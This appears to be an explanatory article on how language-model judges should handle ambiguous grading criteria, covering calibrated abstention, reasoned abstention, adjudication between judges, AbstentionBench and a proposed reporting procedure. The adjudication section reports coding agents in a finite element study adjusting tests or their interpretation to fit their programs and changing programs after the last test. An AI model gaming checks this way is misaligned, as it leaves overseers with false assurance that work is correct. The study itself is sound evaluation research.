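When a judge refers a case, it needs to treat ambiguous terms differently from vague ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who used an ambiguous word can settle its meaning by saying which sense they intended. A speaker who used a vague word can't do this, because the word never had a precise boundary, and drawing one gives the word a new, more exact meaning.

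Whoever wrote the quicksort criterion can answer a referral by explaining what the bound referred to. But whoever wrote "short computations may be omitted" probably never had a number of lines in mind and would have to make a new rule. The report should present that rule as new, and graders should apply it to earlier proofs too, so that all proofs are held to the same standard.

Inconsistent verdicts can help identify cases to refer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system, presented by Dave Wilner, in which a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system flags the case as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy. Such differences can reveal readings that nobody had listed, but a model may also change its verdict at random, so the results need to be compared with repeated runs using the original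 wording.

### Abstention with a guarantee

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed an early method for deciding when a judge should abstain. It applies to judges that compare two texts, and it aims to guarantee that

P(the judge agrees with the human majority, given that its confidence is at least λ) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the rate of disagreement that the user will tolerate, and λ is the confidence below which the judge abstains. The method works as follows:

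1. People label a calibration set, typically 500 pairs of texts.
2. The judge assesses each pair several times, each time after seeing a different set of example judgments by people. Its confidence is the average probability it gives to the preferred answer.
3. The threshold λ starts close to 1 and gradually falls. At each value, the researchers calculate an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people, and they stop before this limit exceeds α.
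4. For new pairs, a cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system abstains.

The upper limit in the third step allows for luck in the calibration set. Suppose the judge is confident about 200 pairs and disagrees with people on 20 of them, or 10%. At the study's 90% confidence setting, the upper limit is about 13%. The threshold is acceptable to a user who tolerates 15% disagreement but not to one who tolerates 10%.

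Jung and colleagues used Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, in that order. Coverage is the share of pairs that received a verdict:

| Texts compared | Target agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot replies | 80% | 79.1% |
| Chatbot replies | 85% | 63.2% |
| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% |

Without abstention, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 78% of the pairs of chatbot replies. With a target of 85%, the method reached at least that level of agreement in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the intended 90%. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would give a verdict on about 632 and leave 368 for people to decide. Up to 95 of its verdicts could contradict the human label. A report should state coverage, the share of pairs that receive a verdict, alongside agreement, because a judge could reach any agreement target by abstaining on nearly every pair. These judges are several generations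 old, so newer ones might achieve higher coverage.

Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each pair of replies and found that people disagreed more on pairs where the method abstained. With a target of 90%, an average of 81.5% of people chose the most common answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on pairs where the method gave a verdict. The difference is statistically significant, but people mostly agreed in both groups, so an abstention is only weak evidence that a pair has two defensible answers.

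The guarantee covers agreement with people, not correctness, and it can hold even when the criterion is ambiguous. If 70% of experts read the quicksort criterion as expected time, the majority label for randomised quicksort is "correct". A judge that predicts this label can be highly confident and report a pass without warning about the other reading. The calculation doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so labels from tests or formal proofs could replace the human ones. The guarantee would then cover correctness, but only under the reading used to produce the labels.

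In later work, the model gives a reason for abstaining. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant for online merchants in which a central model passes requests to specialised ones. They trained the specialised models to abstain for one of four reasons: the request is ambiguous, information is missing, the model lacks the capability, or the request belongs with another model. The specialised model also gives a short explanation, such as the source of the ambiguity, which the central model uses to choose whether to ask the user a question or send the request elsewhere.

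The share of responses that passed the study's checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Both figures combine all four reasons with ordinary requests, so they don't show how well the models recognise ambiguity.

Xie and colleagues used language model judges to label the training data and kept an abstention label only if every judge agreed on the reason. On 1,202 requests labelled by people, a consensus of four judges had a precision of 96.2%, compared with 90.5% for the best single judge, but cost about 20 times as much. The unanimity rule may have removed some of the subtler ambiguous requests, because judges are more likely to disagree about those.

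### Adjudication without a majority vote

A disputed case can also go to another model that re-examines the evidence. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) used this approach in November 2026 to study AI agents that write finite element programs, which calculate how a structure behaves under load by dividing it into small pieces. In 249 runs, the agent submitted a program that failed independent tests, and the researchers wanted to know what was wrong with the agent's own checks.

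Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, read the record of each run. They could assign any of six types of failure and had to give a reason for each and flag any uncertainty. In 104 runs, all three chose the same set of labels, and the researchers kept it. The other 145 runs went to GPT-6 Astra, which saw the full record and the judges' labels, reasons and uncertainty flags, but not their names. The researchers told it not to take a majority vote or defer to any particular judge, and it could add labels that no judge had chosen.

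The number of disputes is high partly because the rule for agreement is strict. If all three judges agreed on each label 90% of the time, independently of the other labels, they would agree on all six only 53% of the time.

The table gives the share of runs with each label, first averaged over the three judges and then after adjudication. It also gives the judges' Fleiss' kappa.

| Failure in the agent's checks | Average judge | Final | κ |
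|---|---|---|---|
| Tests omit relevant cases | 68.1% | 73.1% | 0.61 |
| Checks are too general | 66.1% | 70.3% | 0.67 |
| Tests share an error with the program | 23.4% | 28.5% | 0.73 |
| Agent adjusts a test or its interpretation to fit the program | 10.0% | 12.0% | 0.72 |
| Agent changes the program after the last test | 4.7% | 6.0% | 0.88 |
| Tests are too permissive to catch errors | 3.1% | 4.4% | 0.55 |

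The judges may have agreed so well on whether an agent changed its program after the last test because this is mostly a matter of record. Deciding whether a test is "too permissive" takes more judgment, though kappa is also harder to interpret for such a rare label.

An adjudicator has an advantage over a vote because it can side with one judge that points to a specific untested case over two that missed it. But adjudication still produces a single set of labels, and if a category has two defensible readings, the adjudicator can choose one without saying so, just as any other judge can. All six labels were more common after adjudication than in the average judge's verdicts. The adjudicator, GPT-6 Astra, may have found failures that individual judges missed, or it may have applied the categories more broadly. We can't tell which from the final percentages.

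Hamdi and colleagues made better use of disagreement earlier in the study. They had two pilot judges label some runs, then used the cases where the judges disagreed to sharpen the definitions and add examples. Someone applying the quicksort criterion to many programs could do the same with a small sample before judging the rest.

### Whether models notice ambiguity unprompted

These formats work best if judges report the ambiguities they find. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 20 models recognise questions they shouldn't answer definitively, using more than 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have unclear intent or lack necessary information, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose depends on its unstated weight. A model could pass by asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or pointing out the problem.

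The models often gave a definite answer instead of abstaining, and larger models in the same family did little better. Training for step-by-step reasoning made the problem worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics questions with essential information removed. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose but its abstention stayed the same or fell.

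The researchers found more expressions of uncertainty in the models' reasoning than in their final answers, which were still definite. A user who sees only a judge's verdict would therefore miss any ambiguity mentioned only in the reasoning. A system prompt that described when to abstain made both types of model abstain more often, without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and they were answering questions, not judging solutions. Newer judges seem to have a similar problem, since GPT-6.1-sol often didn't state its premise in Pan and colleagues' test when it had no explicit rule for conflicts. Asking a judge directly whether the criterion has more than one reading is therefore safer than waiting for it to raise the issue.

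Explicitly inviting a judge to abstain creates the opposite risk, because the judge may call a question ambiguous when it is only hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this mistake with the question of where a snake's tail begins, which an anatomist can answer by finding the end of the rib cage, even though the question sounds unanswerable. A judge could likewise declare a proof "open to interpretation" instead of checking a difficult lemma.

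A judge that reports an ambiguity should have to state two readings and give a verdict under each, which a judge that is merely uncertain can't do. Other judges can then apply the two readings to check whether they lead to different verdicts. Including some clear cases with known answers would show whether a judge abstains too often.

### A procedure for judging and reporting

The following steps combine the more informative formats:

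1. **List the readings before judging.** People who know the field should do this from the criterion and its context, before they see any verdicts. Otherwise they may favour a reading that rescues a solution they like. A model can suggest readings, but preferably not the model that wrote the solution. In one of the finite element runs, an agent misread a material parameter in the same way in its program and its tests, so the tests passed.
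2. **Judge each reading separately.** Each judge receives the criterion with one reading written into it. Separate requests are better, because Liao and colleagues found that judges often change their verdict on a rule when other rules appear beside it.
3. **Repeat the runs.** Three runs per judge will expose the most unstable verdicts. If a verdict changes between runs although the reading is fixed, noise is a likely cause.
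4. **Compare the judges within each reading.** If they agree under each reading but the verdict differs between readings, the criterion is ambiguous for this piece of work. If they still disagree within a reading, the case needs a test, a formal proof or an expert.
5. **Publish the results.** The report should give the readings, the verdict and vote under each, any abstentions, and the premise behind a final choice.

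For randomised quicksort, the published report could look like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Criterion | "Runs in O(n log n) time" |
| Verdict for expected time | Correct (five of five judges); about 2n ln n comparisons |
| Verdict for worst-case time | Incorrect (five of five judges); n(n − 1)/2 comparisons |
| Reading specified in the criterion | None |
| Premise used to choose a reading | None |
| Final decision | Referred to the author of the criterion |

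The steps draw on separate studies, none of which tested the whole sequence. With five judges, two readings and three runs, the sequence also takes 30 judgments per program, compared with five for a single vote. But the list of readings has to be made only once for each criterion. If the list contains just one reading, a majority vote may be enough, with a closer look at narrow splits.

For a large set of programs, a judge can report the total as a range. In the earlier example of 100 programs, it can report that 60 pass if the bound applies to expected time and 40 pass if it applies to the worst case. If the author later says the bound applies to the worst case, the 20 disputed programs fail, and nobody has to judge them again.
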